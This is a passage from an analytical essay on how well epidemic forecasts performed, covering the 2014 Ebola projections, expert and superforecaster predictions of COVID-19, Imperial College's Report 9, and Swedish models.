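A different explanation is that the epidemic would never have kept doubling at the same rate. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues examined cases by district in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (2017) and found that most local outbreaks grew more slowly than exponentially from the start. Growth was already this slow by April 2014 in Gueckedou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale aid. Earlier outbreaks in Congo and Uganda had also levelled off after three or four rounds of infection.

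The way Ebola spreads helps explain the pattern. More than 70% of infections may pass between members of the same family or extended family. A patient's relatives are soon all infected or on their guard, so later patients have fewer people to infect. National totals hid this because they combined local outbreaks that started at different times, and WHO did not publish district figures until November.

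A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, new cases per day are proportional to *C*^*p*, where *C* is total cases so far. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. Suppose two epidemics each have 8,000 cases and are initially growing at a rate that, if sustained, would double the total in 20 days. After 120 days, the exponential one has 512,000 cases, while the one with *p* = 0.5 has about 76,000, even without aid.

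Sierra Leone gives reason to be cautious about this explanation. Its epidemic exceeded the projection and peaked in mid-November, two months after Liberia's, with about 750 cases in one week. The CDC says Liberia had a few more weeks to put its response in place. That fits the view that the response mattered and counts against the view that an Ebola epidemic always fades on its own at about the same stage.

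The evidence best supports a mixture of explanations. Exponential growth was a poor assumption over five months, and changes in behaviour slowed the epidemic in Liberia before most of the foreign help arrived. Treatment beds and safe burials then helped end it. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say how many cases each prevented. Reduced contact between people would slow local growth whether it came from official advice or from fear.

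### How other Ebola forecasts did

Many other modellers made the same kind of error. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies. Of 22 models that assumed no new response, 18 projected too many cases. The average percentage error grew by 29% for each extra week of forecast, so looking four weeks further ahead nearly tripled it. Models that limited growth in some way had errors about 90% smaller. This supports the idea that growth was slowing, although the limit could also have made up for aid that the modellers had left out.

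Some forecasts that allowed for a response were also too gloomy. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* (2014) projected that the epidemic would show no sign of peaking by the end of the year, and that better contact tracing and infection control could substantially reduce cases but not stop the spread.

Another review, *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020), found 35 published predictions of Ebola deaths in 17 studies. Only 13 of them, or 37%, fell between 50% and 150% of the actual number. The 37% figure is well known, and Recchia and colleagues quote it in their study of COVID-19 forecasts. Twenty-five of the 35 predictions were too high and ten were too low. The largest overestimate, for Liberia, was about 96 times the real number.

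Only three of the studies that Nadella and colleagues reviewed had predicted deaths. For the rest, the reviewers multiplied the predicted cases by the study's own fatality rate, or by 50% if it had none. Deaths were actually about 40% of reported cases, so a study without its own rate would appear to have overestimated deaths by about a quarter even if it had predicted cases perfectly. If its case prediction was 20% too high, it would fall just outside the range. This can't explain errors of tenfold or more, but it makes the 37% a rough figure.

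Nadella and colleagues also grouped the predictions by their assumptions. Twelve assumed that nobody would intervene, and eleven of those were too high. Since people did intervene, this is weak evidence against the models. Seven assumed that every planned measure would go ahead, and four of those were still too high. This is stronger evidence against the models, because a best-case prediction should usually be lower than what happens. Seven predictions is a small sample, though, and several may share the same mistaken assumptions.

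Epidemic modellers sometimes underestimate outbreaks too. Nadella and colleagues found two studies of the 2009 influenza pandemic that predicted the number of American cases by June 2009. The predictions were 2,000 to 2,500 cases, but there were about 100,000.

### How to recognise a self-defeating forecast

If a warning defeated itself, the danger must have receded after people heard it, with a delay that fits how the harm develops. This timing is the easiest thing to check. Chowell and colleagues think the dire Ebola estimates of 2014 probably prompted the strong international response. That may be true, since officials often see estimates before publication. But Liberia's epidemic began to recede too early for the response to the CDC's September estimate to have been the cause.

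The timing of repairs for the Year 2000 bug doesn't show whether they were needed, because organisations would have made them before the date either way. A comparison with places that made fewer repairs is more informative, but only if those places didn't benefit from repairs made elsewhere. Italy did benefit, because it used software that others had repaired.

Comparisons between districts in an epidemic can also mislead. Governments tend to send help to the worst-hit districts first. Those districts may still have more cases than others afterwards, which makes the help look useless. But help also tends to arrive near the peak, when cases may be about to fall anyway, which makes it look more effective than it was. If officials can't open treatment units everywhere at once, comparing districts that get them earlier with those that get them later can be a fairer test, as long as officials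 don't choose the order according to how the outbreak is going.

A forecaster can also publish two projections in advance, one that assumes a response and one that does not. Meltzer and colleagues published both, so readers can see that leaving out the response does not fully explain their error. Researchers rarely examine the accuracy of forecasts made during an outbreak, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of Ebola forecasts in Sierra Leone.

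To see what would have happened without repairs, an organisation could have copied a random sample of its unrepaired programs to a spare machine, set the clock to January 2000 and counted the failures. Engineers did use such tests to find faults. If governments had collected the results and recorded how serious each failure was, they could have directly estimated what the repairs prevented.

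## What experts expected of COVID-19 in early 2020

Most published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic were too high, but experts surveyed about COVID-19 in early 2020 mostly underestimated cases and deaths. Many gave ranges too narrow to include what happened. Yet in January and February, some scientists and officials were warning of a pandemic, sometimes while others in the same institutions reassured the public.

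### Warnings and reassurances

On 14 January 2020 the WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread from person to person. On 30 January it declared an international public health emergency, and on 11 March it called the outbreak a pandemic.

On 24 January 2020, the medical journal The Lancet published a study that, according to The Sunday Times, compared the outbreak with the 1918 influenza pandemic. The same day, the journal's editor, Richard Horton, warned on Twitter against media overreaction and wrote that the virus seemed to have "moderate transmissibility and relatively low pathogenicity", meaning a fairly weak tendency to cause disease. The British government later cited his tweet to defend its slow start, and Horton accused it of rewriting history. Tom Chivers, a British science writer, discussed the episode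 in UnHerd that April.

In the United States, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters on 25 February that the virus would spread in American communities and that the question was when. Four days later Anthony Fauci, the head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said on television that Americans did not need to change their daily habits at that moment, but that this could change.

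Taken literally, these reassurances described the present rather than forecasting the future. The WHO described the evidence it had, Horton wrote about what was "currently" known, and Fauci spoke about the risk on that day. All of them could have been accurate and still misled people, because the risk on a given day is a poor guide to an epidemic that doubles every few days. Chivers criticised his own first article on similar grounds. Its headline said that the virus would not be the next Black Death, which was true but ruled out only the most extreme outcomes.

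The early Chinese figures were alarming but hard to interpret. By 31 January China had reported 11,821 cases and 259 deaths, a fatality rate of about 2%. The epidemiologist in KevinMD's *How big will the coronavirus pandemic be* (2020) called a rate of 2 or 3% extremely dangerous for a disease that spreads easily, but thought hundreds of thousands of cases must have gone uncounted. If so, the disease killed a smaller share of the people it infected but had spread much further than the figures showed.

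By early March some experts had a reasonable idea of the scale. On 3 March, The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S* (2020) reported that infectious disease specialists were projecting a pandemic possibly as large as the 1957 influenza pandemic, but probably not as bad as that of 1918. The 1957 pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans. COVID-19 killed roughly three times as many Americans in 2020, or about one and a half times as many relative to the population.

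### The American panel

Statements to the press are hard to score, but McAndrew and Reich asked for numbers in their surveys. They invited 72 infectious disease modelers, and 41 took part in at least one of 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020. Between 15 and 22 answered each week.

In the first four surveys, the panel's middle estimates of the coming week's cases were on average about half the reported figures. In later surveys the average error fell to 2.5%, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average. The estimates in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, were still far too low. Recchia and colleagues report that the panel's 80% interval for cases by 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180, while the country reported 33,404.

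In the same survey, the experts estimated the number of cases by 29 March. According to Chivers, the average guess was about 20,000, the true number was 122,653, and only three of the 18 experts gave a worst case that high. Recchia and colleagues give a higher outcome of 139,061, from the panel's own database.

According to the database, reported cases quadrupled in the week to 29 March, doubling about every 3.4 days. At that rate, a forecast that is seven times too low matches the case count from nine to ten days earlier. Laboratories were also testing many more people, so the experts had to predict how fast both testing and infections would grow.

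The experts knew that most infections went undetected but seem to have underestimated how many. Their middle estimates of the share of infections that tests had confirmed were between 6% and 16%. Models fitted a year later suggested that the share might have been as low as 0.1% at the start of March, although those estimates are also very uncertain.

The panel's 90% intervals could still contain the reported figure every week because of how the forecasts were pooled. With 18 experts weighted equally, each expert's distribution makes up 1/18, or 5.6%, of the pooled one, and a 90% interval leaves out only 5% at the top. So a single expert who was certain that cases would exceed 33,404 could have raised the upper limit above that number, even if the other 17 had ruled it out. Three experts who each gave it a one-in-three chance would have had the same effect.

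An 80% interval leaves out the top 10%, so moving its upper limit takes about twice as much dissent as moving that of a 90% interval. If both intervals for 22 March came from the same pooled distribution, the panel gave a 5–10% chance of a figure at least as high as the real one. In each of the first five surveys, the median expert's forecast of weekly cases scored worse than an "unskilled forecaster" who spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert had proposed.

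McAndrew and Reich suggest the pooled intervals may have been too wide. But a perfectly calibrated panel would still get thirteen out of thirteen about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25) if the weeks were independent.

The panel did better on deaths. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, its middle estimate of American deaths by the end of 2020 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which collected the states' figures, counted 336,802. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel gave a 66% chance to more than 100,000 deaths and a 46% chance to more than 250,000. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.29, where lower is better. The second is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, but the experts clearly did not expect a mild outbreak.

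In the same week, the panel's forecast of cases less than two weeks ahead was off by a factor of six or seven, while its forecast of deaths nine months ahead was off by a factor of about two. One likely reason is that a forecast running ten days behind the epidemic misses the number of cases on a given date by much more than the total at the end of the year. The panel may also have been lucky, because the total depended on how governments and the public would behave for the rest of the year. The Pulitzer Center reported in the spring that the panel also expected monthly deaths to peak no later than April, but more Americans died of COVID-19 that December than in April.

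From late April the panel forecast daily cases several weeks ahead in Georgia, Texas and Washington, which had begun to reopen, under two assumptions about each state's restrictions. The forecast whose assumption was closer to what the state did missed by 5 to 23%, and the other missed by 54 to 76%. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to decide afterwards which assumption was closer. They matched Georgia with "no loosening" because it extended stay-at-home orders for people at high risk, even though it was already reopening otherwise.

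### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues asked their 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople the same questions, surveying almost all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The table gives the median forecasts for the end of the year and, in brackets, the share of people whose 75% range contained the outcome.

| | Experts | Laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 (36%) | 20,000 (10%) | 75,346 |
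| Infections in the UK | 4 million (40%) | 250,000 (8%) | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 (57%) | 40 (20%) | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 (42%) | 50 (10%) | 4.55 |

On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, and the laypeople's contained 0.5. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three. Even the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test averaged 0.7.

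The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK for the whole year, but the country had already confirmed 16,060, more than half that number, by 19 April. The forecast left little room for a second wave in the autumn.

The experts underestimated some things, but they thought the disease was about twice as deadly worldwide as it turned out to be. The laypeople greatly overestimated the fatality rate and greatly underestimated the number of infections. They may have been thinking of the cases reported in the news, which left out most mild infections.

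The researchers recruited experts through social media rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for British experts in general. Participants also gave a single number before they gave a range, which tends to keep the range close to that number and makes people look more overconfident. Only the death toll was an actual count. The researchers calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so someone who expected too few deaths would usually have been wrong about infections too. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the large gap between experts and laypeople.

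Other surveys of people without special training in epidemics found even larger errors. For *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Cheese and Coulton (2021) surveyed 823 people in the UK between 18 and 20 March, just after Imperial College had warned in its Report 9 of about 250,000 deaths even with some restrictions. About 62% of the general public and 53% of the doctors and nurses expected fewer than 10,000 deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March in which the public's median forecast for the whole year was passed by actual deaths within 16 days.

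Dominic Cummings, who was the British prime minister's chief adviser at the time, claimed that a few outsiders forecast the pandemic better in March than the government's official scientific advisers. Recchia lists three of them: the data scientist Ben Warner, the AI researcher Demis Hassabis and the mathematician Tim Gowers. The surveys can't test this claim because neither singled out the official advisers. But Cummings named these outsiders after he knew how the pandemic had gone, and the surveys show that outsiders in general did much worse than experts.

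### What superforecasters predicted

On 20 February, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases within a month. Two weeks later, they saw no reason to revise this forecast, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. The count passed 200,000 a day before the deadline, according to the public forecasting question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (Good Judgment Open, 2020). The 3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.94.

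Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counts nearly the same forecast as a success. In early February the superforecasters had expected between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and Law notes that the world reached 200,000 one day early. The upper figure was close as a point forecast, since the WHO's figure for 20 March was about 234,000. But when cases grow that fast, a few days can decide whether the count passes a threshold, so the forecasters had no good reason to be 97% sure that it would not.

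Their forecast was easier to defend on 20 February than two weeks later. In February nearly all of the roughly 75,000 known cases were in China, where the epidemic was slowing. By early March outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea were growing quickly.

The people who wrote the questions did not foresee the scale either. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020), which opened on 21 February, covered deaths up to 1 June. Its highest option was "more than 5,500", so someone who expected a catastrophe had to choose the same answer as someone who expected 6,000 deaths. The death toll had passed 5,500 by 15 March and was about 370,000 on 1 June.

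Later comparisons between forecasters and experts had mixed results, and one bad miss doesn't show that superforecasters were worse. On 25 March Tom Liptay, a highly rated superforecaster, gave an 80% range of 3,000 to 50,000 for American deaths by 13 April, and the total was 22,108. He and a colleague also answered three of the American panel's questions and seemed to be doing better than its members, but Liptay told Chivers that a comparison on three questions was mostly noise. In early May forecasters on Metaculus, another public site, gave a median of 197,000 American deaths by the end of the year, while McAndrew and Reich's experts gave 256,000 and were closer. In June the superforecaster Steve Roth told Law that he doubted Fauci's statement that there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of 2020. Roth expected one in mid-2021, but regulators authorised the first vaccines in December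 2020.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, suggested to Law that experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger and that talented amateurs were better at putting probabilities on events once the crisis had begun. The 3% forecast fits the first point, but there are too few scored comparisons to judge the second.

### The ranking of prepared countries

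In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. In the pandemic's first year, the top two countries had some of the highest death rates in the world, while New Zealand and Vietnam had very few deaths.

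The index's general warning was much more accurate than its ranking. It called global health security "fundamentally weak" and concluded that no country was fully prepared. Scientific American's *Expert Opinion Can’t Be Trusted if You Consult the Wrong Sort of*, a column by a historian of science, attributes the bad ranking to the choice of experts. The panel had many directors of health programmes but no professional political scientist, psychologist or historian, and the column argues that politics decided how well countries responded.

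That explanation is plausible for the United States, which had excellent laboratories and a president who admitted playing down the danger. But it was made in hindsight, and nobody has shown that a panel with more social scientists would have ranked Vietnam above Britain. The index measured countries' capabilities and included no forecast of their leaders' choices. Death rates are also an imperfect test of the index, because rich countries tend to record more of their deaths and to have older populations, and older people are more likely to die of COVID-19. Still, a government that took its high rank as a sign of safety would have made a serious mistake.

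### Was it a failure of prediction?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that officials and journalists failed mainly by treating an unproven danger as if it were no danger, rather than by failing to predict the pandemic. In his view nobody could reliably have predicted it in mid-February, since even the superforecasters missed it and stock prices were near a record high. He wrote that if experts had put the risk at 10%, newspapers should have run headlines about a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic. ProPublica's *How many Americans are really infected with the coronavirus* made a similar argument, excusing bad estimates but not a failure to act.

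Alexander illustrated the difference between belief and action with his old survey about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in it said 15%. The people who signed up did so because they thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the price, not because they were more optimistic.

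His best example from the pandemic is Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. On 6 February she wrongly predicted that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but she also wrote that nobody could rule one out and gave readers good advice, urging them to buy essential supplies.

The reasoning behind this can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of a pandemic, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Taking the precaution is worthwhile on average if

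*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a stockpile of masks costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a pandemic. It is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 1%, so even the superforecasters' 3% would justify it. Closing businesses at a cost of $20 billion to prevent the same harm would be justified only if the chance were above 20%. Alexander is therefore right that the exact forecast hardly matters for cheap precautions, but the difference between 3% and 30% matters for expensive ones. The value of *e* matters for them too, and nobody knew it in February. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis started from the same uncertainty and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, warning in March against drastic measures based on poor data.

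The American panel's forecasts of deaths support Alexander's argument. By mid-March the panel had publicly given nearly even odds to more than 250,000 American deaths, and McAndrew and Reich had sent their results directly to state and federal health agencies. Anyone who waited for better forecasts after that wanted more certainty than the decision required. Some officials had ignored earlier warnings. Shannon Gifford, a superforecaster who worked for the mayor of Denver, told Law that colleagues looked at her blankly when she said in January that the virus might crash the economy.

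But the forecasts of cases count against him, because part of the failure was that experts forecast the worst case badly. Liptay told Chivers that a government should prepare for its 95% outcome, not its 50% one. That is sensible advice only if forecasters know roughly where the 95% outcome lies. A hospital system that had prepared for the top of the panel's 80% interval for 29 March would have been ready for 81,500 reported cases when there were about 139,000. In the British survey, 64% of experts gave a range for deaths that did not contain the outcome. Alexander wanted journalists to ask experts how confident they were, but these experts were much too confident, so their answers would have been misleading.

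Two parts of his argument are also in tension. He treats the superforecasters' 3% as evidence that even the best forecasters could not have done better, but he later doubts that anyone could reasonably have put the risk of disaster outside China below 10%, given what was happening in Wuhan. These were different events, since a disaster could have developed after 20 March. But if the evidence supported a risk of at least 10%, forecasters who thought the danger remote had misjudged it. An anonymous blog post, *A failure of prediction*, argues that they had. It puts the common estimate of the chance of a serious pandemic in early February at under 5% and says that forecasters should have gone much higher. The post was written with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what people could have known at the time.

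Following Alexander's advice would also produce many false alarms. If experts are right to give a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster will happen nine times out of ten. Chivers thinks officials and journalists keep quiet because their warnings would make them look foolish most of the time. He agreed with Alexander about acting on small risks, but his own forecast that April was too optimistic. He saw a 65% chance of fewer than 50,000 confirmed British deaths by April 2021, and the country passed that number in 2020.

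Alexander praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for urging people in February 2020 to prepare. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting the CDC's projection of a million cases. Alexander doesn't count that as an error, because her point was that a disaster might happen. That is fair to Tufekci, but a warning that something might happen can't be proved wrong, so it can't show whether the person who gives it judges risks well. To find out, someone would have to collect all such warnings, including those about forgotten outbreaks, and compare the burden of heeding them with the harm avoided.

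## Epidemic models of COVID-19 and what happened

Many governments used epidemic models to compare policies on COVID-19. The best-known model came from a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, estimated that an epidemic that nobody tried to stop would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

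These figures were conditional projections whose condition was never met, though critics often cite them as a failed forecast. But Ferguson and other modellers also made predictions whose conditions were met, and some of those were badly wrong.

### How Report 9 reached 510,000

The team adapted a simulation it had built for influenza. The simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others in the community. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

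The most important input was the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. The team set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. With an *R*₀ of 2.4, new infections begin to fall once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of the population is immune. Many people are still infectious at that point, however, so the epidemic goes well past 58% before it ends. In the simplest model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share *z* who are eventually infected satisfies

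*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*R*₀*z*)

This gives 88% for an *R*₀ of 2.4, while the Imperial simulation gave 81%. A lower figure is plausible in a model with households and workplaces, because infectious people spend much of their time with relatives and colleagues who have already caught the disease.

The team then assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4%. *UK assessments*, a summary by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), traces this to an estimate of 0.66% for China, which the team adjusted for differences in infection rates between age groups. For Great Britain's population of about 65 million, this gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 470,000 deaths, close to the 510,000 from the full simulation, which accounted for age. The same calculation for the United States gives 2.4 million, slightly more than the simulation's 2.2 million, partly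 because Americans are younger on average.

| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation policy | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression, over two years | 8,700–98,000 | no figure published |

Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it. The most effective version isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and asked people over 70 to avoid contact with others. In the model, it halved deaths and cut peak demand for intensive care by two thirds, but that peak was still eight times what hospitals could provide.

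Suppression meant reducing the reproduction number below 1, so that cases would fall. It required the whole population to reduce its contacts. In the simulation, the government introduced distancing and, in some versions, closed schools whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold, and relaxed the rules when those cases fell. Simulated deaths ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 depending on the threshold and the measures. Distancing had to be in force at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

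The mitigation figure probably influenced British policy more than the forecast of 510,000 deaths did, because mitigation was close to what the government had planned. Mahase (2020) reported in a BMJ news article that the modelling had forced the government to change course, and that 260,000 deaths were expected under the old plan.

### What the death toll can test

By June 2020 the official British death toll was just over 40,000, less than a twelfth of the model's 510,000. That difference doesn't show that the model was wrong, because Britain had closed its schools, shops and offices, and people had changed their behaviour, so the scenario behind the 510,000 never happened. Ferguson and colleagues had called that scenario "unlikely", and thought people would probably change their behaviour even if governments did nothing.

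Defenders of the model also can't subtract the actual death toll from 510,000 and call the difference the number of lives saved by lockdown, since some people would have stayed at home anyway. A later Imperial study estimated that lockdowns and other measures in 11 European countries may have prevented 3.1 million deaths by early May, according to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*. That study's model let transmission change only when a government introduced a measure, so it also counted the effects of any precautions people took on their own as effects of government measures.

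Researchers can test the assumptions in Report 9 more directly. Its fatality rate of 0.9% was reasonable, though perhaps a little low, since Recchia and colleagues later used an estimate of about 1.2% for the UK. Its assumption about how fast the virus spread was worse. Its simulated epidemics started with infections doubling every five days, but Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told MPs that the real epidemic in March was doubling every three or four days.

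Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) re-ran the model in the BMJ paper *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an *R*₀ of about 3.5. Report 9 was therefore too optimistic about *R*₀.

A mistake about *R*₀ affects the estimate of 510,000 deaths much less than it affects the suppression figures. When the team raised *R*₀ from 2.0 to 2.6, deaths with no response rose by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. Deaths under one suppression policy, without school closures, more than doubled, from 47,000 to 110,000. With no response, the virus would infect most people even at the lower *R*₀, so raising it can't add many more infections. Under a suppression policy that barely works, a higher *R*₀ can easily make the policy fail.

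Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon note in *CovidSim Report 9* that the files behind the British results received a certificate from CODECHECK, which independently re-runs published computations. The certificate shows that others could reproduce the tables, but not that the tables were accurate. Edeling and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that the results depended mainly on 19 of the model's 940 inputs, and that the model could magnify uncertainty about those inputs by up to 300%. They also found that the model fitted the observed deaths poorly. A single number such as 510,000 therefore looked much more precise than it was.

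### "Unlikely to exceed about 20,000"

On 25 March, two days after the British lockdown began, Ferguson told MPs that deaths "would probably be unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with intense social distancing, and could be much lower (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). This estimate was for a country in lockdown, whereas his original figure of 510,000 was for a country that did nothing. He had therefore not reduced his worst case, as Reason (2020) explained, although some people took the new estimate as an admission that the original had been more than 25 times too high.

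That also makes the 20,000 a fairer test, because the lockdown did happen. On 5 April, Ferguson gave a range of 7,000 to 20,000, according to Dawn's *UK coronavirus deaths could reach 7,000 to 20,000* (2020). Hospitals alone had recorded 20,000 deaths before the end of April. Ferguson had hedged by saying "unlikely" and by adding that this was "not a detailed projection", but by 10 June, when he next appeared before the committee, the official toll was more than twice his upper figure.

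Ferguson told the committee in June that his team had underestimated how far into the epidemic the country was, according to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*. Report 9 supports this explanation. With an *R*₀ of 2.4, it projected fewer than 20,000 deaths only if the government acted before intensive-care cases passed about 100 a week, and closed schools as well. A national intensive-care audit had recorded 196 COVID-19 patients by about 19 March and 775 a week later. If the government acted only at 400 cases a week, the highest threshold in Report 9, the projected toll was between 39,000 and 98,000. Ferguson's summary for MPs was therefore more optimistic than the projections in Report 9 that best matched the situation.

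On 25 March he also predicted that demand for intensive care would peak in two and a half to three weeks without exceeding national capacity. The number of patients on ventilators peaked on 12 April, 18 days later, and national capacity was sufficient. He expected up to 5% of Londoners, or at most 10%, to be infected over the following months. An Imperial antibody survey that summer put the figure at about 13%. That error fits his explanation for the deaths, since both would follow from underestimating how many people were already infected.

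In June, Ferguson also said that locking down a week earlier would have reduced the final death toll by at least half, The London Economic reported. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, there would have been a quarter as many on the day of an earlier lockdown, so his estimate was cautious. But this calculation assumes that infections kept growing at that rate until the lockdown, although many people had already begun to stay at home.

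### Sweden's missing 90,000 deaths

Forecasts for Sweden are harder to defend because the country never imposed a general lockdown. In April 2020, Gardner and colleagues applied a simulation based on the Imperial model to Sweden's population of 10 million. They estimated about 96,000 deaths by 1 July, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000, and demand for intensive care at least 40 times the country's normal capacity. By 21 July, Sweden had recorded about 5,600 deaths.

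They described the 96,000 deaths inconsistently, in one place as the toll without mitigation and in another as the toll under Sweden's existing policy. They estimated that the policy would reduce deaths by about 15%, so if 96,000 was the figure without mitigation, they expected roughly 82,000 with the policy. Sweden largely kept the policy, so the lower figure can be compared with the actual toll, and it was almost 15 times too high.

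The main error was overestimating how many people would catch the virus. The forecast was that half the population would be infected by late April. Around the end of that month, a survey by the Public Health Agency of Sweden found antibodies in only 7.3% of blood samples from Stockholm, the worst-hit region. The couple of weeks that antibodies take to appear can't explain such a large gap.

#### Voluntary behaviour

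Peter Kasson, one of the modellers, thinks Swedes took far more precautions than the rules required. In Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020), he says his team had expected many more deaths, and that voluntary measures "fundamentally changed the course of the pandemic in Sweden". He and Lynn Kamerlin revised the model in *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020). In the versions that best matched the recorded deaths, large numbers of people isolated themselves.

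This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they added the voluntary measures after seeing the outcome. A modeller who can choose how cautious people were can make almost any model fit a low death toll, even one that is wrong for some other reason. Independent evidence of people's behaviour is more useful. Kamerlin cites studies of Swedes' movements which suggest that at least a third of the population reduced their exposure at work and socially. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist of Sweden, told the UK Parliament that contacts had fallen by 70%.

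If infections fell in proportion to contacts, Giesecke's 70% reduction would lower a reproduction number of 2.4 to 0.72, and one of 3.5 to about 1.05. The epidemic could then shrink or stay roughly level, so the change in behaviour could account for most of the predicted deaths that did not occur. His figure may be unreliable, though, because contacts are hard to measure and he defended the Swedish strategy.

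#### The measures Sweden did take

This was only partly spontaneous. *Minor covid-19 association with crime in Sweden* lists the main measures. On 12 March the authorities banned gatherings of more than 500 people, and on 27 March they lowered the limit to 50. In between, they asked people with cold symptoms to stay at home, people over 70 to minimise contact and everyone to avoid unnecessary travel. They also moved high schools and universities to distance teaching and required restaurants to prevent crowding. Sweden later banned visits to nursing homes but kept schools open for children up to 16, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The first eight months of Sweden’s COVID-19 strategy*.

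Gardner and colleagues' model included the advice to older people and people with symptoms, and the closure of high schools and universities. It left out the limits on gatherings, the restaurant rules and the advice to the general public. Some people whose behaviour Kasson calls voluntary were therefore following official advice that the model omitted.

Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, argue that recommendations achieved about as much in Sweden as legal restrictions did in comparable countries. They ran the Swedish response, so they were judging their own work. Woolhouse told MPs that Sweden's epidemic curve was indistinguishable from Scotland's, which supports their argument. But Sweden's death rate by July 2020 was more than ten times Norway's, and Norway had closed its schools and many businesses in mid-March.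 Kamerlin and Kasson also concluded that the Swedish policy led to more deaths than early, strict controls would have. The forecast of 96,000 deaths was far too high, but a lockdown could still have saved lives.

#### Errors in the model

The modellers also made the avoidable mistake of projecting the growth of early March into May, much as the CDC's modellers had done with Ebola in Liberia. They set the speed of the epidemic from European data in one set of runs, and from the growth in Swedish deaths between 21 March and 6 April in another. People who die of COVID-19 typically do so about three weeks after infection, so those deaths mostly reflected infections from before or just after the first measures.

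Kamerlin and Kasson admit that intensive-care use was lower than their models predicted, including the revised one. They think this was because doctors kept some patients with a poor prognosis out of intensive care. If so, low intensive-care use is not good evidence that few people were seriously ill.

Others think the standard equations are at fault. Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér (2022), in *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden*, looked at the period from autumn 2020 to spring 2021, when Swedish restrictions changed little. Standard models greatly overestimated the spread unless the researchers assumed that people kept reducing their contacts, an assumption that did not match mobile phone data. The models fit almost perfectly when the researchers assumed instead that some people were already immune before the pandemic.

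Prior immunity is one possible explanation, but the good fit doesn't establish it. People who meet many others tend to catch a virus first, and their immunity then slows its spread, even if nobody was immune at the start. A model that assumes everyone has an average number of contacts will therefore overestimate the epidemic. As with Kasson's voluntary measures, the researchers added the assumption of prior immunity after they knew the outcome.

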